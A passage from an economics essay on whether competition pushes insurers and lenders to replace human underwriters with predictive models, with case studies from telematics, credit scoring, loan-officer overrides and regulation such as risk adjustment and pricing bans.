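A successful company can put off adopting a rival's method for years, as GEICO, the American car insurer owned by Berkshire Hathaway, did with telematics. Its competitor Progressive introduced its first telematics product in 1996, using a large box that a mechanic had to install in the car. Progressive added a version that customers could fit themselves in 2004 and launched its current programme, Snapshot, in 2010. GEICO resisted, and ran advertisements making fun of the technology that other insurers offered to curb distracted driving. It was only testing its own smartphone app, DriveEasy, in the summer of 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *GEICO Gets Progressive, Joins Auto Insurers Offering Telematics*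 (2019).

By May 2019 the difference showed in the companies' results. Ajit Jain, who runs Berkshire's insurance business, told shareholders that month that Progressive's loss ratio was about 12 percentage points better than GEICO's. GEICO's expenses were about 7 points lower as a share of premiums, so Progressive was ahead by about 5 points overall. GEICO still gained about 340,000 policies in the first quarter and made a profit of around 9% of premiums.

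Some of the 12-point gap between GEICO and Progressive may reflect GEICO's lower expenses rather than worse drivers. Suppose two insurers cover identical drivers who each cost $700 in claims, and both aim for a profit of 5% of premiums. If one spends 15% of its premiums on expenses and the other spends 22%, the first can charge $875 while the second must charge $959. Their loss ratios are then 80% and 73%, a gap of 7 points without any difference in risk. Seven of the 12 points could have arisen this way if GEICO passed its savings on to its customers. The other 5 could also reflect differences other than risk, such as how well each company handled claims.

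In 2022 Jain called telematics "the biggest culprit" for GEICO's weaker performance, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Berkshire Hathaway's Geico playing catch-up in auto insurance telematics* (2022). He said GEICO might have been ten to twenty years late to telematics and had made a serious effort only in the previous two years, but he hoped it would catch up in the next year or two. His view deserves some weight because he had access to GEICO's internal figures and little reason to exaggerate its failings, though it is an executive's explanation and not a measurement.

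Progressive's account of its advantage comes closer to showing the mechanism. At an investor conference in early 2023, reported by Carrier Management, the company said driving data predicted claims better than anything else it used to set prices. Drivers with the largest discounts renewed at a rate 6% above average, while those who got no discount or paid a surcharge renewed at a rate 16% below average. The chief financial officer expected this sorting to keep Progressive's accident rate below its competitors'.

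Like insurer B in the earlier example, Progressive had to charge risky drivers more as well as charging safe ones less. At first it offered only discounts, which attracted more participants but made it harder to earn a profit. It introduced a surcharge of up to 10% in 2014 and raised the maximum to 40% by 2019 and later to 60%. Drivers who left to avoid a surcharge may have joined GEICO or another insurer, but the renewal figures don't show where they went.

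Telematics can also lower claims by making drivers safer, even if none of them change insurer. In a survey of 1,135 people with a device from their insurer, cited by Insurance Journal, 56% said they had changed how they drove. If so, some of Progressive's customers became safer after they joined. People may exaggerate such changes in a survey, but a better loss ratio alone doesn't show whether customers started driving more safely or the insurer selected safer drivers.

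Ordinary price changes complicate the comparison as well. Progressive raised its prices early after the pandemic, and its policies became relatively cheap when competitors later raised theirs by more. It finished 2022 with its best fourth quarter ever for new car insurance applications, so telematics can't explain all of its growth that year. The same caution applies to any recovery at GEICO in the following years, when loss ratios improved across the American industry.

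Even a company that decides to adopt a better model may not catch up quickly. An analyst at the conference asked why Progressive's rivals couldn't copy the company, since most of them collected driving data through the same supplier, Cambridge Mobile Telematics. The head of Progressive's telematics programme replied that the company had its own algorithm, had spent years learning how to use the data, and filed the algorithm confidentially with state regulators.

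GEICO did move towards Progressive's method, and Jain gave the competitive gap as a reason. But GEICO didn't test an app until 23 years after Progressive's first product and nine years after Snapshot, and it was still growing at the time. Its low expenses gave it a long time to decide. GEICO was deciding whether to add better data to its pricing, so the episode is weak evidence about whether competition would make an insurer replace human underwriters.

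### How credit scoring spread among banks

Credit scoring was a clearer change from human judgment to a formula, especially in small-business lending, where loan officers had relied on their knowledge of the owner. Akhavein, Frame and White (2001) reported in a working paper that 56 of 95 large American banking organisations were using scores for small-business loans by June 1997. A bank might adopt scoring because it feared being left with applicants its competitors had rejected, but it might also do so to reduce bad loans or save staff time, which would be worth doing even if no competitor used scoring.

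The timing of adoption can help separate these motives. If fear of competitors was important, a bank should have adopted sooner when other banks in its markets had already done so. If cost was more important, the banks with the most loans to process should have adopted first, regardless of what their competitors did.

Akhavein, Frame and White (2005), in *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations*, estimated which features of a bank predicted early adoption. Larger organisations, those with more branches and those in the Federal Reserve's New York district adopted sooner. Organisations with many branches but few separately licensed banks also tended to adopt early. A bank run as one company can apply the same formula everywhere, while a group of separate local banks may leave more decisions to local managers. Managers' characteristics had no significant effect.

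Italian banks followed a similar pattern. In *Innovation in the Retail Banking Industry*, Bofondi and Lotti (2006) found that large banks with wide branch networks were the first to introduce credit scoring, and attributed this to economies of scale.

These results fit the fixed-cost explanation better than adverse selection. They describe the banks and their locations, and do not show that a bank adopted scoring sooner after its rivals had. The New York result might reflect pressure from nearby competitors, but banks in a financial centre may also hear about new software earlier or find it easier to hire people who can use it.

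Even if banks did follow their neighbours in adopting scoring, fear of adverse selection would be only one possible reason. They might also have learned from a competitor's experience that scoring works, or a software company might have approached every bank in a city in the same year. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether late adopters' new loans became riskier after their competitors started using scores, and whether the banks whose new loans worsened most were the next to adopt.

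## When human judgment still adds accuracy

A bank that bought a credit-scoring system still had to decide whether a loan officer could override the score. Competition from a better-informed rival gives a firm a reason to adopt the model, but it gives the firm a reason to drop the officer only if her overrides make decisions worse, or if the improvement is worth less than it costs to employ her.

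### What a reviewer has to be worth

Suppose a lender's model handles the clear cases alone and sends 1,000 borderline files a year to a reviewer, which costs $30 a file. She accepts the recommendation on 900 files and overrides it on 100. A correct override gains the lender $2,000, by adding a good loan or avoiding a bad one, and a wrong override loses $2,000. The general formula is:

value of review = *R* × *G* − *W* × *L* − *N* × *c* − *D*

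Here *R* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong overrides, *G* is the gain from each right one, *L* is the loss from each wrong one, *N* is the number of files, and *c* is the cost of reviewing one file. *D* is the cost of delay, such as the profit lost when good applicants accept a faster lender's offer.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 files and overrides the model on 100 of them. Each correct override gains the lender $2,000, each wrong one loses $2,000, the review costs $30,000, and delay costs nothing. If 60 overrides are right, they gain a net $40,000, and the lender is $10,000 better off after paying for the review. If only 52 are right, they gain $8,000 and the lender loses $22,000. The reviewer has to be right 57.5% of the time to break even, so she can be more accurate than the model on the files where they disagree and still lose the lender money. Her accuracy on the other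 900 files makes no difference because she changes nothing there.

A better model can move the lender from the first result to the second even if the reviewer's judgment doesn't change. Suppose she makes 60 right overrides and 40 wrong ones with the old model, and a new model corrects 16 of the old one's mistakes. She used to catch eight of these, so she now agrees with the model on those files and no longer overrides it. She made the same mistake as the old model on the other eight, so she now overrides the new model's correct recommendations. She now makes 52 right overrides and 48 wrong ones.

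| | Reviewer keeps the final say | No review |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $10,000 | $0 |
| New model | $10,000 | $32,000 |

The baseline in the table is the old model with no review. If the reviewer keeps the final say, she makes the same 1,000 decisions as before, so the lender gains nothing from the new model. A rival that uses the new model without a reviewer does $22,000 better.

The lender could also review only some of the borderline files. If it could tell in advance which 200 files would produce the 100 overrides, review would cost $6,000 instead of $30,000. The lender would then gain $2,000 even if only 52 of the overrides were right and 48 were wrong.

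In lending, a correct override also rarely gains the same amount that a wrong one loses. If a good loan earns $500 and a default loses $5,000, an officer who approves applicants the model rejected must be right 91% of the time to break even, while one who rejects applicants the model approved needs to be right only 9% of the time. A lender might sensibly let officers reject applicants the model approved but not approve those it rejected.

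The value of overriding a model's rejection also depends on which models competitors use. If their models are similar, an applicant rejected by one lender has probably been rejected by others. A loan officer who can identify the good borrowers among these applicants has little competition for them, but one who can't will attract bad risks from the whole market.

### Lenders that replaced people with models

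Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied the first wave of credit scoring at a company that lent to car buyers with low incomes or poor credit records. Until June 2001, the company didn't look at credit histories. Its dealership staff asked buyers about their income and debts, recorded only part of what they learned, and required at least $600 down from everyone.

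It then introduced a scoring algorithm. The riskiest buyers now had to put down as much as $1,500, while safer buyers could borrow more for a better car. Interest rates averaged close to 30% and barely varied with the score, because state law capped them. The algorithm separated good risks from bad ones quite well. In the first year, 50.3% of the safest third of borrowers repaid in full, compared with 30.5% of the riskiest third.

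Einav and colleagues compared loans made in 2000 with those made in the year after the change. Profit rose by about $1,000 a loan, when the average loan was about $9,000. Some high-risk applicants could not meet the larger down payment, and those who still bought a car defaulted less often. Low-risk borrowers defaulted about as often as before but took larger loans at the same high interest rates. The two effects contributed similar amounts to the rise in profit.

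Before scoring, profits differed greatly between dealerships. The 2009 draft found little evidence that these differences narrowed afterwards, but the published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (2013), reports that scoring did narrow them. That would make sense if some dealerships had been much better than others at judging customers, and scoring made this skill less important.

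The company began using credit reports, changed its down payments and moved decisions to headquarters all at once, so the $1,000 does not measure how much better a formula is than a person with the same information. Dealership staff might have achieved some of the gain with the credit reports.

*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, makes a cleaner comparison using 140,000 car loan applications randomly assigned to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a default rate 6.8% lower in relative terms, so a 10% default rate would fall to about 9.3%. The version published in *Management Science* reports that people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but that people did much worse as loans became riskier or more complex, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable.

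Incentives explain part of the gap. An American car dealer can send one application to several lenders, so an underwriter who wants to win business is tempted to charge too little. An underwriter can't do this when a formula fixes the price, although the lender that owns the formula might still be tempted to set prices too low.

People also struggle to combine many facts. Liu (2022) compared loan officers' decisions at a Chinese small-business lender with those of a machine-learning rule, using more than 30,000 loans from 2011 to 2015. The rule did better, even though the officers could telephone people to gather soft information. The officers used fewer of the recorded facts and gave too much weight to whatever stood out.

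Jansen and colleagues compared human underwriting with full automation. Their result is strong evidence against having people decide every application, but it doesn't show whether lenders should let people change a few of the algorithm's decisions.

### More discretion for suppliers

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, addressed that question more directly with an experiment on trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The 428 suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, whose neural network scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. In December 2018, half the suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider that let them adjust the limit to reflect their own knowledge.

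The suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, their late payments fell by 13% more than those of the other suppliers, and fewer of their unpaid bills went to collection agencies.

The improvement came from private companies with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for private companies with an account or for companies listed on the stock market. Costello and colleagues took this as a sign that the model could already use public information about a business, so people had an advantage only where that information was missing.

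Discretion made payments worse among customers who bought from many suppliers. But orders rose by 68% more at the suppliers with the slider, so some of those suppliers may have knowingly accepted riskier customers to win sales. A company that judges reviewers only by defaults would count such decisions as mistakes.

The experiment gives good evidence that discretion caused the improvement, but only over a short period and for interest-free loans. Some suppliers could already depart from the recommendations while others had to follow them strictly, so the experiment does not compare full discretion with none. The researchers did not preregister which customer groups they would compare, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall result. The model is from 2018, and a newer one might find more information about companies without social media accounts.

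### A lender that brought its loan officers back

At a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020. A model then made them alone until the middle of 2023, when the company hired new officers and gave them the final say over the model's recommendations. The company did this mainly to grow, because the model was rejecting too many applicants. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their expected losses.

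The model uses more than 20,000 variables and, for some applications, language models and image recognition. After it produces a report, an officer meets the applicant online for about half an hour. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that the officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest, while the model had recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2%. They also gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay.

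In the May 2026 version of the study, the officers' terms were more profitable than the model's on 57% of the loans and earned an average of about 1,044 yuan more per loan, before paying the officer. In the earlier version (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the officers' terms were more profitable on 52% of the loans but earned an average of about 223 yuan less per loan. The loans and the officers' profits were the same in both versions, so the results differ only because the estimate of what the model would have earned changed.

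That estimate is hard to make because the model had recommended rejecting 61% of these applicants. For them, the 2025 version assumed the company would have lent at the model's suggested interest rate. The 2026 version assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. That rate was lower, so the model's estimated profits fell.

Both versions also assumed that the risk of default would have been the same without the officer. If an officer approved someone the model had rejected and the borrower defaulted, the calculation didn't count the loss that following the model would have avoided. The calculation also left out applicants whom officers rejected. The 57% is better evidence about how officers set loan sizes and interest rates than about whether they should have approved these borrowers. In the 2025 version, differences in loan size had by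 far the strongest link with the officers' gains and losses.

The study is more useful for showing when review works. Chen and colleagues identified soft information from the comments officers wrote on their decisions. The table shows how much each circumstance changed the officer's contribution, as a percentage of the amount lent. The average contribution was 0.21%.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
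|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support for the borrower | +0.46 points |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flows | +0.44 |
| A client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | +0.22 |
| The officer decided at the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 |
| The officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| The borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

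One loan officer commented that a food producer's son was willing to help pay the interest. A model would have trouble finding that out, but it can read a borrower's other debts from credit records more reliably than a person can. This suggests letting officers override decisions for reasons like the son's offer, but not because they interpret the credit records differently. Such reasons explain only a small part of why some of the officers' decisions did better than others, so this rule would still allow many bad overrides.

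Officers' incentives also matter. In July 2024, the company began to judge them explicitly on defaults as well as on how many loans they approved. The loss associated with a shared home town fell from 1.57 points to 0.31. However, the effect of busy hours grew from almost nothing to a loss of 0.60 points, perhaps because careful review is harder in a hurry.

Encouraging loan officers to question an AI's recommendations may also improve their decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, of Arizona State University, in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to do this. Questioning every recommendation takes time, so a lender would still want to know how many extra overrides this produced and what they were worth.

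### Language models as underwriters

Business insurance has been harder to automate than car loans because an underwriter has to read inspection reports, accounts and other documents that differ for every customer. Language models can now read these documents too. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) tests a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One copy of the model drafts a recommendation, a second looks for mistakes, and the first revises the draft before a human underwriter decides.

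In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The model missed this on its own, but a second copy of the model caught it. Across 500 cases, the system's recommendations matched the decisions of experienced underwriters 92% of the time without the second copy and 96% with it. The number of risky customers that the system would have wrongly accepted fell from 18 to 5.

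These figures don't show whether an insurer's underwriters improve on the model. Roy and Singh treated the experts' decisions as correct by definition, so every disagreement counted as the model's error, even if the model's decision was better. They had no record of later claims to show which decision was right, and they don't report how often a reviewer overrode the system. They ran the tests in late 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger.

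The tests provide better evidence about the cost of review. An underwriter working alone needed about two hours per case, but only five to ten minutes to check and adjust the system's recommendation. At the wages of $50 to $60 an hour that Roy and Singh assumed, each check costs between $4 and $10. If the cost of review in the earlier example fell from $30 to $10 a file, the reviewer would need to be right on only 52.5% of her overrides to break even, instead of 57.5%.

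So a language model can make review more worthwhile by making it faster, even though it leaves the reviewer fewer mistakes to correct. But a reviewer who has only five minutes may just accept the recommendation. Roy and Singh warn of this tendency and suggest regular audits that compare how often underwriters accept recommendations with how often the recommendations are right.

Some insurers use AI but leave the decision to people. Mike Maletsky, a vice-president at Hiscox, said AI helped its underwriters see more data about risks but that they still made the decisions (Davis, 2026, *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human*). An insurer might do this because its underwriters are more accurate than the AI, because customers or regulators expect it, or because it has not yet tested letting the AI decide.

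### When old data stop predicting

A human reviewer who adds little in an ordinary year may be valuable when conditions change suddenly. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automated and human underwriting of American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Lenders tended to automate more loans above a certain credit score, which differed from lender to lender. Borrowers just above and below that score were otherwise similar, so Khoei could compare their loans almost as if the lender had assigned them to automated or human underwriting at random.

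Before the pandemic, automated loans and loans approved by people did about equally well. Afterwards, the automated loans defaulted more often. The cut-offs were at fairly high credit scores, where Jansen and colleagues had also found little difference between people and the algorithm in normal times, so this doesn't contradict their results.

The human underwriters had reacted to the crisis by making smaller, shorter loans and lending less relative to the value of the car. Khoei suggests that they expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest. They may also have known that credit scores were misleadingly high because many borrowers had permission to postpone their payments. The models were trained on data from years when neither was a problem.

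Loans from fully automated lenders also defaulted more often than loans from lenders that used both methods. The extra defaults came mainly from borrowers with lower incomes, lower credit scores and larger loans relative to the value of their cars. The two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one around the cut-offs.

Adverse selection may have added to the automated lenders' losses. If human underwriters offered less to people whose jobs looked insecure, those people had a reason to borrow from an automated lender that still offered the old terms. Khoei found no meaningful change in borrowers' recorded incomes or employment checks, but a borrower who feared losing her job might have had the same records as one who didn't. The data do not show where rejected applicants went, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

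How much a lender should pay for this protection depends on how often such crises happen. In the earlier example, the lender lost $22,000 a year on review when 52 of 100 overrides were right. If 75 were right in a crisis year, the lender would gain $70,000. A permanent team of reviewers would pay for itself only if at least about one year in four was a crisis year.

A smaller permanent team of underwriters might be worth keeping even if crises are rarer. Lenders that used both models and underwriters sent only a few more loans for human review during the pandemic, because their underwriters were already busy and hiring new ones was slow. A lender that has dismissed all its underwriters would find it even harder to add human review. It could tighten its model's rules instead, but someone would have to notice that the model was wrong and decide how to change it.

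### When the algorithm knows less than the seller

An algorithm that buys houses can start out knowing less than the seller. It can use sale records, floor area and location, but the owner knows about the damp in the basement and the noise from next door. Local buyers can discover some of these problems by visiting.

Suppose a company's algorithm values 100 similar-looking houses at $300,000 each, but half are worth $280,000 and half $320,000. The company offers $285,000 for any of them, expecting to make $15,000 a house before resale costs. All 50 owners of the worse houses accept. Most owners of the better ones can get more from a buyer who has seen the house, so only the ten who need to sell quickly accept. The company loses $5,000 on each of the 50 worse houses and makes $35,000 on each of the ten better ones. Its average profit is about $1,700 a house instead of $15,000, although its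 valuation was right on average across all 100 houses.

A person could help here by looking at the houses. Suppose the company pays $500 to inspect each of the 60 houses before it buys. The inspector correctly rejects 40 of the worse houses and wrongly rejects one of the better ones. The company avoids $200,000 in losses, gives up $35,000 in profit and pays $30,000 for the inspections, so it is $135,000 better off. A more complex formula using the same records would not help if they contain no information about damp.

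Zillow, the American property website, ran a business of this kind but announced in 2021 that it was closing it after heavy losses. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. A forecasting error that affects a whole market can lose money even if the company buys houses at random, so Zillow's losses don't measure how much its sellers and local buyers knew. But adverse selection can add to such losses, because owners are most likely to accept an offer when it is too high.

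Lenders face a similar difficulty when a competitor knows the borrower's industry, as the specialised banks studied by Blickle and colleagues do. A bank that automated its decisions and lost this knowledge could suffer adverse selection even if its model were as good as its competitor's.

### Turning soft information into data

The specialist's advantage shrinks if others can record what it knows. To judge a farm loan, a bank once had to send an officer who understood crop rotation and could inspect the barns. A lender can now learn some of this from satellite images. *Information Span in Credit Market Competition* (He, Huang and Parlatore, 2024) distinguishes this kind of progress, which widens the range of things that data cover, from progress that makes existing data more precise.

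Suppose 1,000 farms apply for loans, and a farm repays only if it has both sound finances and good management. 800 farms have sound finances, 800 are well managed, and 640 are both. Two banks run the same kind of financial test, which passes every financially sound farm and half of the unsound ones. One bank, the specialist, also sends an officer who can recognise good management. The table shows what share of each bank's loans would default if it had no competition, and how two improvements available to both banks would change that share.

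| | General bank | Specialist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 28.9% | 11.1% | 17.8 points |
| The financial test becomes perfect | 20.0% | 0% | 20.0 points |
| Satellite data reveal half of the badly managed farms | 21.0% | 11.1% | 9.9 points |

Either improvement helps the general bank make fewer bad loans. A perfect financial test helps the specialist even more, because none of the well-managed farms it chooses will fail for financial reasons. The specialist learns nothing new from the satellite data, since its officer has already visited the farms, but the data help the general bank avoid some of the farms that the specialist would reject.

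A full model of competition between the two banks, by He and colleagues, gives a similar result. Wider data reduce the general bank's winner's curse, and if they cover enough of the specialist's soft information, the general bank starts to earn a profit. But more precise data often increase the specialist's advantage, especially when the data are already good. A bank losing its best borrowers to a specialist may therefore gain little by buying a more accurate version of the score both already use.

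Wider data can also make a human reviewer less useful. When the model's data include satellite images showing that a farm is badly managed, the loan officer no longer has to correct its recommendation. This may be why suppliers in the trade credit experiment gained nothing from using discretion with private companies that had social media accounts. But an officer can still be worth keeping if she learns things that nobody has recorded. At the Zhejiang lender, officers' comments about family support were associated with higher profits even though the model already had 20,000 variables.

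Now that those comments are written down, a language model could use them to assess a borrower who applies again, or to look for the same signs in other applications. Someone, or another system, would still have to get this kind of information from new applicants, for example by asking a food producer whether his son will help pay the interest.

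## Rules that weaken the pressure

A law can weaken the pressure on less accurate firms by forbidding all competitors to use a predictor, removing the profit from using it, or giving them all the same prediction. A law that requires a person to take part in the decision regulates how a firm decides, but not what it gains by deciding more accurately than its rivals.

### Bans on a predictor

The European Union has banned insurers from pricing by gender since late 2012. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets health insurers vary premiums only by age, family status, area and tobacco use (Dionne and Rothschild 2014, *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*). California is one of three US states that forbid home insurers to use credit history in pricing (Taylor, Turland and Weill 2025, *Last Resort Insurance*).

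In the earlier example, such a ban would stop insurer B from taking insurer A's low-risk drivers. If neither company may separate the drivers who cost €400 a year from those who cost €800, both can charge everyone €600 and break even indefinitely.

If A and B had voluntarily charged everyone €600, B could break the arrangement at any time by undercutting A on the low-risk drivers. Dionne and Rothschild use this reasoning to argue that a single price is likely to survive only if the law imposes it or another rule makes such undercutting unprofitable. A's managers may think a single price is fairer, but they can't safely charge it unless B has to do the same.

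Insurers have sometimes ignored a useful predictor even when no law stopped them from using it. Thomas (2007), in *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification*, notes that British life insurers still made no allowance for smoking about 20 years after researchers had linked it to early death. He suspects that many senior executives smoked, or had friends and relatives who did. Coarse pricing like this can last as long as no competitor starts using the predictor.

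A ban also has to cover close substitutes for the forbidden trait. If B finds a permitted predictor that is right 80% of the time, A's total loss falls only from €100,000 to €60,000. A ban that covers only prices may leave B free to use the trait when deciding where to advertise.

Customers can also undo a ban if they are free to go without insurance. Suppose low-risk drivers will pay at most €500 for cover that costs insurers €400. At a single price of €600 they all leave, and insurers have to charge the remaining drivers €800. High-risk drivers would have paid that much without the ban, so nobody has gained and the low-risk drivers have lost their insurance.

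### Whether bans do more harm than good

If everyone must buy the same full cover, Dionne and Rothschild find that a ban on risk classification only moves money from low-risk to high-risk customers. A cautious person who didn't yet know her risk would prefer the ban, because it protects her from paying more if she turns out to be high-risk. But when insurers can offer different amounts of cover, they respond to a ban by sorting customers with a menu of policies, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, and low-risk people end up with less cover than they would like.

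The main argument against bans is that a government can help high-risk customers just as much without leaving low-risk customers underinsured. Suppose half of all drivers have an expected loss of €180 a year and half €420. Under a ban, each low-risk driver pays €60 towards the cost of a high-risk driver but has only partial cover. The government could instead sell everyone compulsory cover for half of the damage at €150, and let insurers price the other half by risk, at €90 and €210. Low-risk drivers would pay €240 in total and high-risk drivers €360. Each low-risk driver would still contribute €60 to a high-risk driver's cover, but everyone would be fully covered.

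This argument compares a ban with fine-grained pricing plus social insurance. Dionne and Rothschild accept that a ban may still be better than fine-grained pricing alone for a government that wants to help high-risk people. Thomas doubts that governments would provide the social insurance. In life insurance, he writes, government payments of this kind are meagre or don't exist in most countries, and the companies that want to price freely often also want the state to provide less.

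Thomas also rejects the assumption that adverse selection always makes insurance work worse. He proposes to judge a rule by its loss coverage, which is the share of a population's expected losses that insurance pays for:

loss coverage = expected losses of the people who buy insurance / expected losses of everyone

His example has 10,000 low-risk people with a 1% chance of a loss and 2,000 high-risk people with a 4% chance. All losses are the same size, and the expected number of losses is 180.

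| Pricing | Price per 100 of cover | Low-risk buyers | High-risk buyers | Losses covered | Loss coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By risk | 1 or 4 | 5,000 | 500 | 70 | 39% |
| Single price, some adverse selection | 1.60 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 44% |
| Single price, severe adverse selection | 1.86 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 65 | 36% |

In the second row, 1,000 low-risk people give up their insurance and 500 high-risk people buy it. Those who join are four times as likely to need it as those who left, so in this example a ban raises loss coverage if more than one high-risk person joins for every four low-risk people who leave. The high-risk group starts with lower take-up here, but a ban can raise loss coverage even when both groups start with the same take-up. The University of Kent's *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* gives a smaller example in which half of each group buys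 insurance at first, and a ban raises loss coverage from 50% to 56%.

Whether a real ban would lead to the second row or the third depends on how strongly each group responds to price. Thomas knew of no data on this for high and low risks separately. His measure also leaves out what people pay, and he assumes that insurance doesn't make them careless. The measure can't help a government choose rules for compulsory car insurance, because every law-abiding driver has cover whatever the price.

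Thomas argues that in such markets, competition to divide customers more finely adds expense without a clear benefit, much as Wykle argued about credit scores. He cites a study of Germany, where insurers introduced many new risk categories after the government deregulated car insurance in the 1990s, but neither total damage nor the average price fell. He makes an exception for an insurer that finds a way to cover people whom all others reject, because it takes no good customers from its competitors.

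Pricing risk more finely can do more good where customers can reduce their own risk, as owners of houses exposed to wildfire can. But in *Welfare Impacts of Climate Risk Classification*, Boomhower and Fowlie (2025) expect only a limited response, mainly more clearing of vegetation around the riskiest fifth of the Californian houses in their sample, even though they assume that owners make every investment that pays for itself. Poorer households would bear more of the cost. Those in the bottom 40% of the national income distribution face about twice the wildfire risk of those in the top 10%.

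### Risk adjustment

A regulator can let insurers know who is risky but stop them from profiting from that knowledge. Under risk adjustment, insurers with healthier or safer customers pay into a fund, and insurers with sicker or riskier customers receive money from it. The Affordable Care Act combines risk adjustment with limits on pricing.

Suppose A and B must both charge €600. Without risk adjustment, each low-risk driver earns an insurer €200 and each high-risk driver costs it €200, so B still has a reason to aim its advertising and service at low-risk drivers. If the risk-adjustment fund charges insurers €200 for each low-risk driver and pays them €200 for each high-risk one, B makes nothing on either, so a better predictor would no longer help it choose its customers.

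The regulator has to predict risk too. If its formula puts 80% of drivers in the right group, drivers labeled low-risk cost €480 on average and those labeled high-risk cost €720, so the regulator sets the payments at €120. B then earns €80 on a low-risk driver who is labeled correctly. It earns €320 on one mislabeled as high-risk, because it receives €120 instead of paying it. B earns an average of €128 per low-risk driver, compared with €200 before. Skimming is less profitable, but an insurer that predicts more accurately than the regulator can still profit by looking for drivers the formula mislabels.

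### Sharing what insurers know

A regulator could give every insurer the better prediction instead of making it less profitable. Italy's insurers have asked for more detailed driving records, including ten years of history instead of five and the cost of each claim. Companies may analyse the same records with different skill, so Cosconati and colleagues simulate a central bureau that combines the insurers' risk estimates and gives every insurer the result.

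The bureau gives more weight to the more precise insurers. At the precision estimated for car insurers in Rome, the best company's estimate would count about 2.4 times as much as the worst company's. The combined estimate's error would have a standard deviation of roughly €370, about a third of the best company's. This assumes the companies' errors are independent. If they rely on much of the same data, the combined estimate would be less accurate.

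The researchers compare the bureau with their privacy rule, which makes every insurer as imprecise as the least precise one in the market, and with an ideal case in which all insurers know each driver's true risk.

| Change from the present market | Shared bureau | Privacy rule | True risk known to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average premium | −21.6% | −4.2% | −25.7% |
| Consumer surplus, all drivers | +15.7% | +3.6% | +16.9% |
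| Consumer surplus, low-risk drivers | +78.3% | −0.6% | +132.2% |
| Consumer surplus, high-risk drivers | −33.4% | +6.9% | −73.5% |
| Insurers' average profit | −5.9% | −1.8% | −5.6% |

Consumer surplus is the value a driver gets from a policy after paying for it. The percentages are hard to interpret because the model measures surplus from an arbitrary zero. In euros, the bureau makes low-risk drivers about €374 better off and high-risk drivers €203 worse off, for an average gain of €85. The privacy rule leaves low-risk drivers €3 worse off and high-risk drivers €42 better off.

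Premiums fall under both policies because the most precise insurers lose their advantage and have to compete harder on price. At present, companies' quotes for the same driver vary so much that a small discount often doesn't change which company is cheapest. The bureau also brings quotes closer together by giving every company the same estimate, so a small discount can win the customer. The privacy rule leaves quotes scattered, so premiums fall much less.

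The bureau also changes which insurer covers which driver. Drivers no longer end up with a company because it misjudged them, and companies that handle claims cheaply attract more risky drivers. This saves €12 per contract on average. The two least precise companies benefit the most, and one of them nearly doubles its market share.

If all insurers shared the same risk estimate, an insurer that is less accurate because it relies on its agents' judgment would be under much less pressure to adopt a better model. The shared estimate would already include whatever its rivals' algorithms had found. But if the insurer let its agents adjust that estimate and they made it worse, its prices would again be less accurate than its rivals'.

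Because the data cover only new customers, the bureau would probably have a smaller effect across the whole market. The simulation also holds each insurer's precision fixed. In practice, a company that must share its estimates with rivals has less reason to pay for good ones, and Cosconati and colleagues warn that the policy could reduce innovation. The combined estimate would then get worse over time.

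### Price caps

A price cap can increase the pressure on a less-informed firm because it stops the firm from charging more. If the law limits A and B to €660, B charges its low-risk drivers €440 and its high-risk drivers the maximum. A still loses €30,000 in the first year and raises its price to the €660 limit. It then loses about €13,700 in the second year and €23,200 in the third, and its annual loss eventually reaches €45,500 instead of shrinking towards zero. A then has to find a better predictor or leave the market.

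The cap hurts B too, since B loses €140 a year on each high-risk driver it keeps. If the law allows, B will refuse to renew their policies. In Taylor and colleagues' model of the Californian home insurance market, companies reject everyone whose expected cost is above the regulated price and leave them to the FAIR Plan.

California has tried to prevent this. For a year after a major fire, insurers can't drop customers because of wildfire risk in the affected zip codes or the ones next to them. Taylor and colleagues compared zip codes just inside and just outside the boundary. Insurers dropped fewer customers while the rule applied, but in the following year they dropped at least 80% more than they otherwise would have. Elsewhere in the state, the insurers most affected by the rule became more likely to stop writing new policies. The study shows how insurers respond when they can't charge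 enough, but it doesn't show whether well-informed insurers leave first, because it doesn't separate them from the rest.

### Laws that keep a person in the decision

Unlike a ban or a shared bureau, a rule requiring people to review decisions doesn't make competitors equally accurate. If it applies to all of them, they all have to pay for reviewers, but they can still compete by spending as little on review, and letting it change as few decisions, as the law allows.

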